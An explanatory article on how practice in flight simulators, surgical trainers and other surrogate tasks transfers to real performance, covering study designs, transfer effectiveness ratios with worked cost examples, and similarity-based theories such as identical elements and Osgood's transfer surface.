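# Transfer of practice from simulators and surrogate tasks to real-world expert performance

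## What it means for practice on a substitute to transfer

A student pilot in a ground trainer, a mock cockpit that stays on the floor while its instruments respond to the controls, is practicing one task to get better at another. Flying the airplane is the target task, the real task that the practice is meant to improve. Operating the trainer is a surrogate task, a task practiced in place of the target task. Stitching a plastic organ is a surrogate task for a surgeon, as playing a war game is for an officer. Transfer is the effect that practicing one task has on later learning or performance of another. Much of the research on transfer comes from aviation, where real practice is expensive and some of it is too dangerous to attempt.

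Transfer can be positive, zero or negative. It is positive if time in the trainer lets the student learn to hold an altitude in the airplane sooner. It is zero if the student then needs just as much time in the air as someone who never used the trainer. It is negative if the practice leaves the student worse off than no practice. *Simulation Can Be Habit Forming* (Ranaudo, 2018) explains that this can happen, for instance, when a habit from one setting interferes with what the pilot must do in another. Results can differ between maneuvers within one course. *Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature* (Neal, Fussell and Hampton, 2020) describes an experiment in which beginners did part of their training in a cockpit replica and showed positive transfer on 33 of 34 flying tasks.

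To tell which of these has happened, a researcher needs a criterion, the measured standard of performance on the target task, and the choice of criterion can decide the result. In 1949 Williams and Flexman, at the University of Illinois, reported two experiments with Link trainers, the best-known early ground trainers. In the first, students spent zero, two or four hours in the trainer, and the criterion was the flight time each then needed before flying solo. The groups did not differ significantly. The second used a different Link model and required three errorless trials on selected maneuvers. Students with trainer practice needed 28% fewer trials in the air and made 22% fewer errors than students without it. *Synthetic Flight Training Revisited* (Williges, Roscoe and Williges, 1972) reports the experimenters' explanation: students must be able to land before they can fly solo, landing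 depends on what the pilot sees outside, and the early Link could not easily teach that. The solo-flight experiment alone would have suggested that the trainer taught nothing, although the two results are not cleanly comparable because the device changed along with the criterion.

### The devices

Ground trainers are nearly as old as organized flight training. Around the end of the First World War, students got the feel of the controls by running "grass-cutters", airplanes with wings too short to fly, up and down a field. The Link "Blue Boxes" of the Second World War followed, and flight schools still widely used one wartime model some thirty years after its invention. In 1969 Trans World Airlines and American Airlines each reported that experienced pilots could reach the standard for a new aircraft type entirely in a simulator. Some airline courses now involve no flying at all. Bürki-Cohen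 and Go (2005) point out in *The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots* that graduates of such "zero flight time" training first fly the real airplane with passengers aboard, though under supervision.

Williges and colleagues reserve the word "simulator" for a device that represents one specific vehicle, and call a device that represents a whole class of vehicles a "trainer". Later usage is looser. The devices that come up most often are these:

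- A full flight simulator replicates the cockpit of one specific type of aircraft, with a view out of the windows and a system that gives the pilot sensations of motion.
- A flight training device replicates the instruments, panels and controls, in an open or enclosed cockpit, and need not move.
- A desktop trainer runs flight software on a personal computer, usually with a stick or yoke attached.
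- A bench model is a physical object on a table, such as a pad of artificial skin, on which a medical trainee practices a procedure.
- A virtual reality simulator generates the scene by computer and shows it in a headset or on a screen, sometimes with hand controls that push back.

### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who reports that a simulator "works" may mean any of four things:

- trainees improve in the simulator;
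- scores in the simulator correlate with skill at the real task;
- training in the simulator improves performance of the real task;
- real outcomes improve, such as crashes or deaths.

Only the claim about real performance is a claim about transfer, and people often support it with evidence for one of the others.

Improvement in the simulator is the easiest to show. A student who flies the same simulated approach twenty times will probably fly it better on the twentieth, partly from learning to fly and partly from learning the machine, such as how stiff its controls are and when its crosswind arrives. If the scores mostly reflect knowledge of the machine, they won't reliably show who can fly. *Measurement of Effectiveness for Training Simulations* (Korteling, Oprins and Kallen, 2013) treats improvement in the device as necessary but not sufficient. There is no reason to expect trainees who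 don't improve in the simulator to improve in the airplane.

Whether a score predicts later performance needs a separate check. In 2004 Taylor and colleagues gave 75 pilots an instrument proficiency check, a test of flying by instruments alone. A third of them took it in a desktop trainer, a third in a flight training device and a third in an airplane, and everyone then took a second check in an airplane. According to Neal and colleagues' summary of the study, results on the first check did not predict results on the second. One group took both checks in an airplane, so the problem may lie in the check as much as in the devices.

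In chess, a score can track real skill even though practice on the scored task would be close to useless. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, showed people positions from grandmaster games for five seconds and asked them to rebuild each one from memory. Among 25 rated players, those with higher ratings tended to recall larger groups of pieces together. Recall is therefore a fair indicator of playing strength, but drilling it would not necessarily produce strong players. Ericsson (1988), in *Skilled Memory and Expertise*, considered whether a person with no knowledge of chess could acquire superior memory for positions. Anyone who did so by memory technique alone would score like an expert without knowing which move to play.

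A correlation of this kind usually arises because real skill produces the score. Training the score directly need not produce the skill.

Helping Babies Breathe, a program that uses simulated births to teach birth attendants to resuscitate newborns, provides a well-documented case of improvement that did not transfer. In *A one-day "Helping Babies Breathe" course*, Ersdal, Vossius and colleagues found that the course improved how staff at a rural Tanzanian hospital performed in simulations seven months later, but not how they managed real newborns. *Low dose high frequency*, a page by the training-equipment maker Laerdal, gives the figures. The share of staff who passed a simulated resuscitation rose from 18% to 74%, but at real births the number of babies they suctioned or ventilated did not change, and they used stimulation, another basic step, less often than before.

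Better performance at real births might still not have changed outcomes. If staff had begun to ventilate babies sooner, deaths would have fallen only to the extent that late ventilation had been causing them. In a hospital where most newborn deaths came from infection or extreme prematurity, the death rate might hardly have changed. A small hospital may also have too few deaths in a year for anyone to distinguish a real improvement from chance.

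Much of the evidence for simulators does not measure real performance. *The Value of Air Combat Simulation* (Waag, 1991) groups studies in that field by whether they measured pilots' opinions, improvement inside the simulator, or transfer to the air. It reports solid evidence of transfer only for manual weapons delivery. Opinions are a weak substitute for measuring transfer. Korteling and colleagues cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Alliger and others in which trainees' ratings of their training did not correlate strongly with their later performance on the job.

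### How researchers test for transfer

In the most convincing design, one group trains in the simulator, a control group trains only on the real equipment, and both then perform the same task on the real equipment. Ideally, the researcher also measures everyone's performance before training. If the groups were alike at the start, the simulator is the likely cause of any difference at the end. If both groups continue practicing on the real equipment until they reach a set standard, the researcher can also calculate the transfer effectiveness ratio, which is the amount of real practice saved per hour in the simulator.

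In a common variant, both groups train in a simulator, and one feature of it differs between them. Lintern, Taylor and colleagues (1997), in *Transfer and quasi-transfer effects of scene detail and visual augmentation*, taught beginners to land in a simulator with either more or less detailed scenery, then counted how much landing practice each needed in the airplane before an instructor let them fly solo. This comparison shows which scenery is better for training, but finding out whether the simulator is worth using at all would require another group with no simulator training.

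Even a well-controlled experiment measures the combined effect of the device and the teaching. Williges and colleagues describe a crude visual trainer that helped private pilots in one study but did not help military pilots in another. Researchers attributed the difference to the quality of instruction. Standardizing the training gives a researcher more control, but it may also make the training less like what schools and squadrons do.

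Some tasks, such as a real forced landing, are too dangerous to assign to an unprepared control group. Researchers can then only observe whether simulator-trained pilots succeed on their first real attempt. Success is reassuring, but without a comparison it does not show that the simulator was responsible.

Because airplanes are expensive, many researchers run a quasi-transfer study, in which they test pilots in a second, more realistic simulator instead of the airplane. Sparko, Bürki-Cohen and Go (2010), in *Transfer of Training from a Full Flight Simulator*, trained 20 pilots in a full flight simulator and 20 in a cheaper device with a moving seat, on maneuvers such as engine failure during takeoff. They then tested all 40 in the full flight simulator. This design can show whether the cheaper device prepares pilots for the full simulator about as well as the full simulator itself does.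 Researchers still have to assume that the training carries over to the airplane. The design also favors the group that trained in the test machine, because those pilots already know its quirks. A finding of no difference is therefore somewhat more persuasive than a finding that the full simulator trains pilots better, provided that the study is large enough to detect a difference.

Quasi-transfer studies are now the majority. Neal and colleagues found 26 airplane transfer studies published from 2004 to 2018, fewer than two a year. Sixteen were quasi-transfer studies, and 10 tested pilots in the air. Neal and colleagues suspect that simulators are too costly, and too heavily booked for training, for researchers to get time on them.

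A before-and-after comparison has no separate control group. The researcher compares the same people before and after simulator training, or a new class with the records of an older one. This is cheap and often suits hospitals, where the aim is to change a whole ward's practice at once. However, anything else that changed over the period, such as staff, equipment or the mix of patients, could explain the result. Vadla (2023), in *Increase in newborns ventilated within the first minute of life*, reports that presumed fresh stillbirths fell from 3.2% to 0.7% after a hospital introduced simulation practice as part of a quality improvement program. The proportion of newborns ventilated rose from 8.5% to 12.9%, then fell to 10.6% and 9.4% in the years after the program. This partial reversal makes a coincidence less likely, because a steady background trend would have continued, but it does not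 show how much of the change came from the simulation rather than the rest of the program.

Korteling and colleagues also describe a backward-transfer study, in which someone already competent at the real task tries the simulator. If that person can perform the task there, the researcher assumes that learning will also transfer from the simulator to the real task. Such a study is useful for screening out bad devices but not much more, because an expert may cope easily in a simulator that would teach a beginner very little.

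### Performance during practice and lasting learning

All of these designs leave open when to test. Testing at the end of training is easiest, but it can lead to the wrong conclusion. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) distinguish "performance", the temporary changes measurable during or just after practice, from "learning", the relatively permanent changes that support later retention and transfer. They review many experiments in which a method of practice raised one and lowered the other.

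In a well-known 1979 experiment, Shea and Morgan asked people to knock over small wooden barriers in a set order as fast as they could. Each person practiced three orders, with 18 trials of each. One group finished all the trials of one order before starting the next, while the other practiced the three in an unpredictable mixture. The first group was faster during practice, but the second did better overall when tested ten minutes and ten days later, especially when the test was also mixed. The second group also did better on an order that nobody had practiced.

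The same pattern appears in less artificial tasks. British postal workers who practiced typing postcodes for several hours a day reached a given standard in fewer days, but those who spread their practice out retained the skill better. Badminton players who mixed three kinds of serve did worse in training than players who practiced one kind at a time, but later served better, even from the side of the court where they had not practiced. In an experiment by Kerr and Booth, children who had practiced throwing beanbags at a target from two and four feet away were more accurate from three feet than children who had practiced only from three feet. Soderstrom and Bjork suggest this is because varied practice teaches a person to adjust a general movement, while fixed practice teaches one version of it.

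Bjork (1999) warned that learners can be misled by their own performance during training. An instructor watching the scores can make the same mistake. Simulators make this especially easy because an instructor can stop a maneuver and repeat it immediately. A trainee who practices ten engine failures in a row will handle the tenth impressively. The instructor could use the same controls to spread those failures over several sessions, though the scores in each session would be less even.

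Most of these experiments used tasks far simpler than flying or surgery, and there is less evidence from clinical simulation. *Simulation instructional design features* (2025), a review of 31 studies with clinical outcomes, lists spaced practice among the features that appear to help, but most of the features it covers were examined in only one to four studies each. Results from the newborn resuscitation program are also consistent with a benefit from spacing. After the one-day course failed to change practice, Mduma, Ersdal and colleagues studied weekly workplace sessions of three to five minutes. Their paper, *Frequent brief on-site simulation training and reduction in 24-h neonatal mortality*, reports fewer deaths in the first day of life. The weekly sessions also added practice time and took place where the births happen, so spacing may not explain the whole reduction.

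A good test of transfer needs a delay and a real task, and early flight research seldom had both. Williges and colleagues found in 1972 that most simulator studies had not measured retention. The exception they singled out, a 1958 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, retested people after four months, but only in the trainer.

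## Measuring how much real practice a simulator saves

To decide how many hours to schedule in a trainer, a flight school needs to know not only whether it helps students but also how much flying each hour replaces, and whether the flying saved is worth more than the trainer hour costs. Money has long been the main reason for measuring this. Durose (1982), in *An evaluation of some experimental data on the cost effectiveness*, quotes an airline administrator who said in 1970 that if simulators did not save money, the airlines would easily have convinced themselves that training in the air was better in every way.

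### The three measures

Three measures compare how much real practice a control group and a simulator-trained group need to reach the criterion.

- Percent transfer = (control group's real hours − trained group's real hours) ÷ control group's real hours × 100
- Transfer effectiveness ratio (TER) = (control group's real hours − trained group's real hours) ÷ trained group's simulator hours
- Incremental transfer effectiveness ratio (ITER) = (real hours needed after less simulator practice − real hours needed after more) ÷ the extra simulator hours

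*Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning* (Payne, 1982), a guide for Air Force researchers, gives an example in which control students need ten hours in the aircraft and simulator-trained students need five, so percent transfer is 50. If the trained students spent five hours in the simulator, the transfer effectiveness ratio (TER) is 1.0, meaning that each simulator hour saved one flight hour. If they had spent twenty hours in the simulator, percent transfer would still be 50, but the TER would be 0.25. Percent transfer leaves out simulator time, so it cannot show whether the flight hours saved were worth the simulator hours used.

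The TER averages over all the simulator hours, so a good TER can hide a final hour that saved almost no real practice. Stanley Roscoe, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, argued in 1971 that each added hour in a simulator should save less real practice than the hour before. Orlansky and String (1977), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Flight Simulators for Military Training*, attribute this to the learning curve, in which people improve quickly at the start of any kind of training and slowly later. The ITER measures the savings from only the latest block of practice, so a school can use it to decide when to stop. Simulator time pays for itself as long as the ITER is higher than the cost of a simulator hour divided by the cost of an hour on the real equipment.

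Roscoe illustrated the argument with invented data for a ten-hour course. The real data came from an experiment at his own university.

### The Illinois experiment

Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, studied beginners learning to fly a Piper Cherokee, a light airplane, in the fall and winter of 1971–72. They assigned the students at random to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a Link GAT-1, a ground trainer for light aircraft. Instructors could use those hours whenever they liked and for any part of the trainer syllabus, which ran from basic control by instruments to emergencies and cross-country navigation. The criterion was the final flight check for a private pilot's certificate. (Orlansky and String describe it, mistakenly, as the first solo flight.)

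An hour cost $16 in the trainer and $22 in the Cherokee, including $8 for the instructor in both. The last column below shows each group's average hours multiplied by those prices.

| Trainer hours | Flight hours to pass | Flight hours saved | Percent transfer | TER | ITER | Cost per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.42 | – | – | – | – | $999 |
| 3 | 40.26 | 5.16 | 11 | 1.72 | 1.72 | $934 |
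| 7 | 38.62 | 6.80 | 15 | 0.97 | 0.41 | $962 |
| 11 | 37.93 | 7.49 | 16 | 0.68 | 0.17 | $1,010 |

At $16 an hour for the trainer and $22 for the aircraft, a trainer hour breaks even if it saves 0.73 hours of flying. The first three trainer hours cost $48 and saved about $114 of flying. The next four cost $64 and saved $36, and the last four cost another $64 and saved $15. All eleven hours together cost slightly more than they saved, even though the students who had them needed the least flying. Povenmire and Roscoe used a curve drawn through the results to put the best stopping point between the fourth and fifth hours.

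The seven-hour group shows why the average ratio is a poor guide. Its TER of 0.97 is well above break-even, and training its students cost less than training students with no trainer time, but stopping at three hours would have cost even less. Callender's *Transfer and Cost Effectiveness as Guides to Simulator/Flight Training Device Use* recommends that schools train a task in a simulator whenever its TER exceeds the break-even ratio, which would lead them to use all seven hours.

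One likely reason an hour in a trainer could save 1.72 hours in the air is that pilots waste less time in a simulator. Orlansky and String suggest that a pilot might make 30 landings an hour in a simulator but only six in an aircraft, because in the simulator there is no need to fly around the airport between attempts. For studies that count attempts instead of hours, Callender includes this difference in time per attempt in the calculation. If each simulated landing saved half a real one, but a real landing took ten minutes and a simulated one took two, each simulator hour would save two and a half hours of flying. For realistic devices, however, Callender assumes that an attempt takes as long in the simulator as in the aircraft, which would badly understate the value of a simulator for landing practice.

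### How firm the Illinois figures are

The averages include only the 46 students who passed, out of 65. The pass rate was 70% with no trainer hours, 93% with three, 64% with seven and 59% with eleven. Differences that large would arise by chance almost half the time, so they are no evidence that trainer hours affected who passed, but the groups of 14 to 20 students were too small to rule out an effect. The students who failed were mostly slow learners who had still not flown solo after nearly all their permitted hours with an instructor. Losing 41% of a group this way would leave its quicker students and make its average look better than it should. If the pass rates reflect a real difference, the eleven-hour group probably saved even less than the table shows. The cost column also leaves out whatever the school spent on students who failed.

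A smaller problem inflates the estimated savings instead. The course had a limit of 50 hours, but instructors let three control students exceed it because they had no trainer time. All three passed, after 50.8, 51.2 and 53.7 hours of flying. Without them, the control average falls to about 43.7 hours and the ratio for the first three trainer hours drops from 1.72 to 1.13. Excluding them overcorrects, because it removes slow students from only one group, but even then the first three trainer hours save more money than they cost. The seven-hour course no longer does, falling short by a couple of dollars.

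The timing of the flight checks also narrowed the differences between students' times. Students needed about 25 hours to cover the material, however fast they learned, and slow students tended to take and pass the check when the semester ended, whether or not they flew as precisely as the others. To avoid this, Povenmire and Roscoe used scores from checks that each student took about every ten flight hours. They fitted a straight line to each student's scores and calculated when the line reached the average standard of those who passed. The savings were similar, at 4.59, 6.22 and 7.19 hours. But individual students now varied so widely that chance alone would produce group differences this large about 29% of the time, compared with 0.14% for the flight-check times.

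The agreement between the two sets of averages does not support diminishing returns as strongly as Povenmire and Roscoe thought, because both sets come from the same few students. The evidence that some time in the trainer saves flight time is fairly good. But the exact shape of the curve after three hours depends on differences of 1.6 and 0.7 hours between groups of about ten people, which makes it too uncertain for a school to base precise plans on.

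A more serious problem is that an earlier experiment with the same model of trainer gave the opposite answer on whether eleven hours is worth the money. In the summer of 1969, Povenmire and Roscoe gave students 11 hours in a GAT-1 and found a saving of 11.0 flight hours, a TER of 1.0. The later study's fitted lines give a saving of 7.2 hours for its eleven-hour group, a TER of 0.65. At the later study's prices, each 1969 student would have saved $66 by using the trainer, while each student in the later group lost about $18.

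Povenmire and Roscoe noted that the difference could easily be chance, but they also believed the trainer had become less effective. In 1969 the trainer was new, and so were most of the instructors, who presented it to students with enthusiasm. By the second study most instructors had used the GAT-1 for years and lost patience with its breakdowns. The weather may have mattered too. In the fall, when flying conditions were good, instructors saved the trainer for the bad days ahead, so students often got much of their trainer time after finishing most of their flying lessons. None of these explanations was tested. If any of them is right, a school that buys the same trainer cannot count on the same ratio.

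A simulator with positive transfer can still lose money. *Simulators for Training and Profit* (Hopkins, 1976) describes an experiment by Jacobs and Roscoe in which nine beginners trained in a simulator that did not move. They spent a little over seven hours in it and saved 2.2 hours of flying, a TER of 0.30. The simulator cost $10.60 an hour and the airplane $28, so the school needed a TER of 0.38 to break even and lost about $17 per student. Percent transfer also depends on what is measured. For this group, it was 56 based on the time needed to reach the criterion in the airplane and 37 based on the errors made along the way.

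### Results across military and airline studies

When the American armed forces were planning to spend about $300 million a year on simulators, Orlansky and String collected what was known about them for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon. The Department of Defense had set a goal of cutting flying hours by 25% but acknowledged that no formal study supported the figure.

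Orlansky and String calculated TERs from reports issued between 1967 and 1977. The TERs ranged from −0.4 to 1.9, with a median of 0.45, and percent transfer ranged from −11 to 90, with a median of 31. The sample covered civilian and airline courses as well as military ones. The two measures correlated at only 0.49, so a simulator that scores very well on one may have an ordinary score on the other. Orlansky and String could not explain the wide range, because the studies differed in devices, tasks, pilots and teaching all at once. They also could not explain most of the negative values, although they wrote elsewhere in their report that they had found no study showing simulators to be ineffective.

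For large aircraft, a simulator can save money even with a mediocre TER. In the mid-1970s the median simulator cost about 12% as much per hour to operate as its aircraft. At that price, an hour in the simulator has to save only about seven minutes of flying to break even, and a TER of 0.45 means that it saves 27. The Illinois trainer needed a much higher ratio because the airplane it replaced was small and cheap. Orlansky, String and Chatelier, in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Military Training*, later put the median TER at 0.48, from 34 ratios in 22 studies, and the operating cost at 8% of the aircraft's. These military cost figures leave out crew pay and the purchase price of the simulator. The median TER also summarizes ratios that are themselves averages over a course, so a course at 0.45 could still include many final hours that save less than seven minutes.

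The cost of a flight hour is uncertain. One Navy study compared two programs for pilots moving to the P-3C, a four-engine patrol aircraft. The new program raised simulator time from 9 hours to 24 and cut aircraft time from 15 hours to 9, saving 0.4 flight hours for each extra simulator hour. The simulator and the syllabus were also new, and either could have accounted for part of the saving. At the study's figure of $2,284 per flight hour, the Navy would recover the simulator's $4.2 million purchase price in about two years. Orlansky and String found another Navy file that listed the same aircraft at $602 an hour, which would lengthen the payback period to nine years. They could not explain the difference between the two hourly costs.

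All of these ratios also assume that only the amount of simulator practice changes. At American Airlines, captains learning to fly the Boeing 727 spent 12 hours in the aircraft and 28.5 in the simulator in 1967, but only 1.3 and 19 by 1974. The airline had centralized its training, set specific performance objectives and let pilots advance as soon as they met them. Because simulator hours fell along with flight hours, the incremental formula gives a negative number, even though the training was very successful by the airline's figures. Orlansky and String point out the same problem with a related index, the flight substitution ratio, which was negative for four commercial aircraft.

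### A ratio for surgery

One result from medical research shows how easily the TER can lose its meaning when another field borrows it. In *Effectiveness of Immersive Virtual Reality on Orthopedic Surgical Skills and Knowledge Acquisition*, Lohre, Bois and colleagues (2020) reported a ratio of 0.79 for a virtual reality (VR) trainer and concluded that an hour of VR practice could substitute for 47.4 minutes of training in an operating room.

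In the study, 18 senior orthopedic residents in Canada trained for a reverse shoulder replacement, in which the surgeon swaps the positions of the joint's ball and socket. Nine practiced in VR for an average of 10.4 minutes, and the other nine watched a surgical video for an average of 16.1 minutes. Each resident then performed the main part of the operation once on a cadaver, and surgeons who did not know how the resident had trained scored the work. The VR group did much better, averaging 15.9 on a standard checklist of surgical skill, compared with 9.4 for the video group. It made critical errors in 15% of the early steps, compared with 65% for the video group.

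That is good evidence that ten minutes of this VR module prepares residents for a cadaver procedure better than one video does, but it doesn't show how many operating-room hours the module saves, because nobody in the study trained or was tested in an operating room. The VR group finished the cadaver procedure 8.2 minutes sooner on average, and 8.2 divided by 10.4 matches the 0.79. So the numerator is the difference in how long one operation took, which is not necessarily the amount of training time saved. In the Illinois study, the numerator was the difference in how much practice people needed to become competent.

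The difference in speed was not statistically significant (P = 0.13). Speed was also a poor sign of skill here because, as Lohre and colleagues acknowledge, some residents in the video group finished quickly by skipping important steps. If more of them had skipped steps and lowered the group's average from 25 minutes to 15, the ratio would have been negative even though the surgery was worse.

The 47.4-minute figure is 0.79 multiplied by 60. Residents used the module for about ten minutes, so this calculation assumes that another fifty would have saved time at the same rate. Roscoe's argument is a reason to doubt this, and the study also has slight evidence of a plateau, since residents who repeated the module got faster but their module scores did not change significantly.

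The study's claim that VR was 34 times more cost-effective is even weaker. The calculation compares a $46 VR session with a course costing $2,000 including travel, and adjusts by the TER. But the control group in the experiment watched a video, which would have cost far less than $2,000.

Lohre and colleagues compare their 0.79 with an average of 0.33 for flight simulators and 0.42 for a keyhole surgery trainer, but caution that a direct comparison across fields is impossible. To support a claim about operating-room time, a study would need to compare how much supervised operating two groups needed to reach the same standard, one that learned the operation under supervision in the operating room and one that used VR first. Whether patients then did better would have to be measured separately.

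### Where counting hours does not work

The formula starts from the amount of real practice a control group needs, and that figure is missing when a task is too dangerous to give to a control group. According to Orlansky and String, Apollo astronauts each spent almost 1,000 hours in simulators before flying to the moon, and there was no real practice for those hours to replace.

In an ordinary course, a school that never practiced a certain emergency in the air saves no flight time by adding it to the simulator syllabus, but the added hours still count in the denominator of the transfer effectiveness ratio (TER). The TER falls, and the course appears less efficient because the school has taught something it could not teach before. A school that cut simulator hours to improve the ratio might well cut the emergency training first.

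The measures also ignore how far a student exceeds the criterion, so one who barely passes counts the same as one who passes easily after the same number of flight hours. Researchers can instead hold the amount of practice constant and compare how well students perform. In one of Payne's examples, simulator-trained students average 10.5 on a 12-point scale and control students 8.75, a percent transfer of 20. This method detects better performance but doesn't give a number of hours saved to compare with a cost. Orlansky and String also recommended measuring errors and near-accidents in flight, and found that researchers rarely did so.

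Counting the hours saved also doesn't measure retention. A student who passes after 38 flight hours instead of 45 misses seven hours of real flying that might have helped the skill last. Lane (1986), in *Skill Acquisition Curves and Military Training*, warns that too little training can make a skill harder to keep and use later. Povenmire and Roscoe did not retest their students months afterward, so some of the hours saved could have been spent later on refresher training.

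Finally, some tasks have no agreed standard, or no way to tell when someone has met it, so the hours needed to reach it can't be counted. A private pilot must pass a flight check, but a fighter squadron training in peacetime to stay ready for war has no equivalent test. Orlansky and String estimated that this kind of flying accounted for 65 to 75% of the military's variable flying costs, while the basic pilot courses used in most transfer studies accounted for about 10%. They found no systematic attempt to work out how cutting flying hours would affect combat readiness.

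## Theories that predict transfer from similarity

A flight school can calculate a transfer effectiveness ratio only after it has bought a trainer and trained students on it. To choose a trainer beforehand, it needs to predict transfer from features of the surrogate and target tasks. Most theories that make such predictions hold that practice on a surrogate helps to the extent that the surrogate resembles the target task, but they disagree about what has to be similar.

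### Identical elements

*The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) reported experiments that gave strong evidence against the idea that studying Latin and mathematics strengthens general powers such as attention and reasoning. Many nineteenth-century educators had believed that it did, and that students could then use these powers on anything.

In one experiment, six people estimated the areas of paper shapes by eye. Each then practiced for one to two thousand trials on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimeters, guessing each area and then checking the true figure. Their average errors fell to 4 square centimeters or less. Afterward they estimated the original shapes again, without checking their answers.

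On rectangles of the practiced shape, the six people's average error roughly halved, from 14.0 to 7.2. On triangles, circles and other shapes of similar size, it fell only from about 18 to 14, and two of the six got worse. One person, identified as "Be.", cut their error on these new shapes from 28.0 to 5.2, while the other five, taken together, did not improve. Thorndike and Woodworth explained that Be. had noticed a tendency to guess wrong in one direction and had learned to correct for it, which works as well for a triangle as for a rectangle.

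Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task probably helps with another only where the two share "identical elements". Thorndike later gave the example of addition, which helps with multiplication because multiplying includes adding. Their experiment on estimating areas had only six people and no control group. But repeating a test should, if anything, raise the second score, so the lack of improvement is hard to dismiss. The result is weaker evidence about Latin, since estimating areas is a much narrower skill than reading a language.

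The theory's weak point is its definition of "element". Thorndike meant mental processes that involve the same brain activity, which nobody could observe. He also counted general principles and ideas of method as elements, and if "correct for your usual error" can be an element, almost any two tasks might share one.

Two experiments described in *Transfer*, a National Academies review chapter on training, show that the outward look of a task can be a badly misleading guide to whether practice will transfer. MacKay (1982) asked people who spoke both English and German to repeat one sentence twelve times, as fast as they could. They were just as fast when they switched to the other language, although their mouths made entirely different movements. Logan and Klapp (1992) had people do arithmetic with letters, where A + 2 = C, for twelve sessions of nearly 500 problems each. Each extra step through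 the alphabet added 486 milliseconds to the answer time at first, but only 45 by the end. With ten new letters, the time per step returned almost to its starting level.

The results probably differed because practice had changed different things in the two groups. The speakers could already pronounce both languages, so they improved at putting together the meaning, which the two sentences shared. The letter group had stopped counting and begun to remember answers, which did not help with new letters. A researcher who listed the elements of letter arithmetic from its instructions would have included counting and wrongly predicted a great deal of transfer.

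### Osgood's surface

In 1949 the psychologist Charles Osgood tried to resolve a contradiction in the research. Textbooks taught that the more similar two tasks are, the more they interfere with each other, yet people learn by repeating the same task, where the similarity is greatest. Osgood proposed treating the similarity of stimuli, the cues a person responds to, separately from the similarity of responses. Much of his evidence came from experiments in which people memorized a list of pairs, such as the letters "c.m." with the word "elated", and then learned a second list with different cues, different responses or both.

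He drew the results as a three-dimensional surface. One horizontal axis shows how similar the stimuli are, from identical to unrelated. The other shows how similar the responses are, from identical through unrelated to directly opposed. The height of the surface shows the predicted transfer, which is positive above zero and negative below.

A light switch can illustrate all four corners. Suppose that someone is used to pushing a switch up to turn on a light.

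| Cue | Response | New situation | Predicted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Identical | The same kind of switch, up for on | Strongly positive |
| Identical | Opposed | The same kind of switch, down for on | Strongly negative |
| Unrelated | Identical | A lever on a coffee machine, up for on | None |
| Unrelated | Opposed | A lever on a coffee machine, down for on | None |

When the cues are identical, predicted transfer drops quickly as the responses diverge, and it is already negative when the responses are unrelated. As the cues become less alike, positive and negative transfer both shrink toward zero, but the responses still determine which of the two occurs.

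The danger is therefore greatest where cues are similar but the required responses are opposed. A familiar cue brings the old response to mind, and nothing about its appearance shows that the response is now wrong. An unrelated response might only waste time, but an opposed one moves the machine in the wrong direction. Some aircraft accidents fit this pattern. For a simulator, the surface implies that more realistic cues increase the benefit of practicing the right response but also the harm of practicing a wrong one.

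### How well the surface has held up

The evidence for the cue axis is fairly good. In the 1940s, Gibson and Hamilton ran parallel experiments with the same geometric figures as cues. Hamilton kept the responses the same and found that earlier learning helped less as the figures became less alike. Gibson changed the responses and found that interference also shrank as the figures became less alike. Both effects were close to zero when the figures were unrelated.

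Support for the response axis is much weaker, especially for opposed responses. Osgood described his points for these as hypothetical. Steinberg (1966), in *The Effects of Meaningful Similarity and Practice in the Transfer of Training*, tested that part of the surface on 72 students. Each learned to answer 15 letter pairs with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same pairs. Five of the new adjectives were similar in meaning to the old ones, five were unrelated and five were opposed. The surface predicts that the similar ones are easiest to learn and the opposed ones hardest. Steinberg found no significant difference in how many trials the students needed, how fast they answered or which mistakes they made.

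Earlier tests had given conflicting results. As Steinberg's summary shows, Bugelski and Cadwallader (1956) found that people recalled similar responses worst, and Wimer (1964) found that people learned opposed responses in fewer trials than unrelated ones. Dallett (1962) found the order Osgood predicted for similar and unrelated responses, but the difference was not significant.

These failures may be specific to words and not apply to controls. Steinberg notes that direct opposites such as "high" and "low" are awkward in experiments because people already associate them strongly. Someone who remembers that the old answer was "high" can use that to recall that the new one is "low". A driver could do the same with a reversed lever, but only with a moment to think. Verbal experiments therefore don't show how dangerous the region is for fast movements.

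In *The role of similarity of stimuli and responses in learning*, Baek and Papaj (2025) tested the surface on movements by training bumble bees on artificial flowers of different colors. The bees had to feed normally from some flowers and rob nectar from others by bypassing the flower's opening. Bees that switched between similarly colored flowers made more failed visits if the technique changed and fewer if it stayed the same, as the surface predicts. But experienced bees handled flowers faster than beginners regardless of what had changed. Baek and Papaj call this mixed support. It suggests that a learner can improve overall and still suffer interference on a particular action, so a single overall score could hide either effect.

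The surface also cannot represent a change in which cue goes with which response. Suppose a new stove has the same four burners and the same four knobs as the old one, but connected differently. Every cue and every response is identical, so the surface predicts maximum benefit, but experiments with rearranged word pairs usually find strong interference. Dallett drew a separate surface for such cases in 1965. Anyone comparing a simulator with a real cockpit would need to check that each cue goes with the same response in both, as well as that the cues and responses themselves match.

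### Counting shared rules

Singley and Anderson (1989) defined "element" more precisely. In their theory, a skill consists of production rules, each of which specifies an action to take when a condition holds. Transfer to a new task depends on how many of the required rules the learner already has.

Consider two imaginary text editors and the job of deleting words that someone has marked on a printed page.

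| Rule | Editor A | Editor B |
|---|---|---|
| If the page shows a marked word, find it on the screen | Yes | Yes |
| If the cursor is not on the word, move it there with the arrow keys | Yes | Yes |
| If the cursor is on the word, press Control-D | Yes | No |
| If the cursor is on the word, press F1 to select it | No | Yes |
| If the word is selected, press Delete | No | Yes |
| If the word is gone, look for the next mark | Yes | Yes |

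Editor A requires four rules and editor B requires five, with three in common. A person who knows A already has 60% of the rules for B and must learn two. A person who knows B has 75% of the rules for A and must learn one. If every rule takes equally long to learn, those percentages are also the predicted savings in training time. The predicted savings depend on which editor the person learns first, and a single rating of the editors' similarity could not capture that difference.

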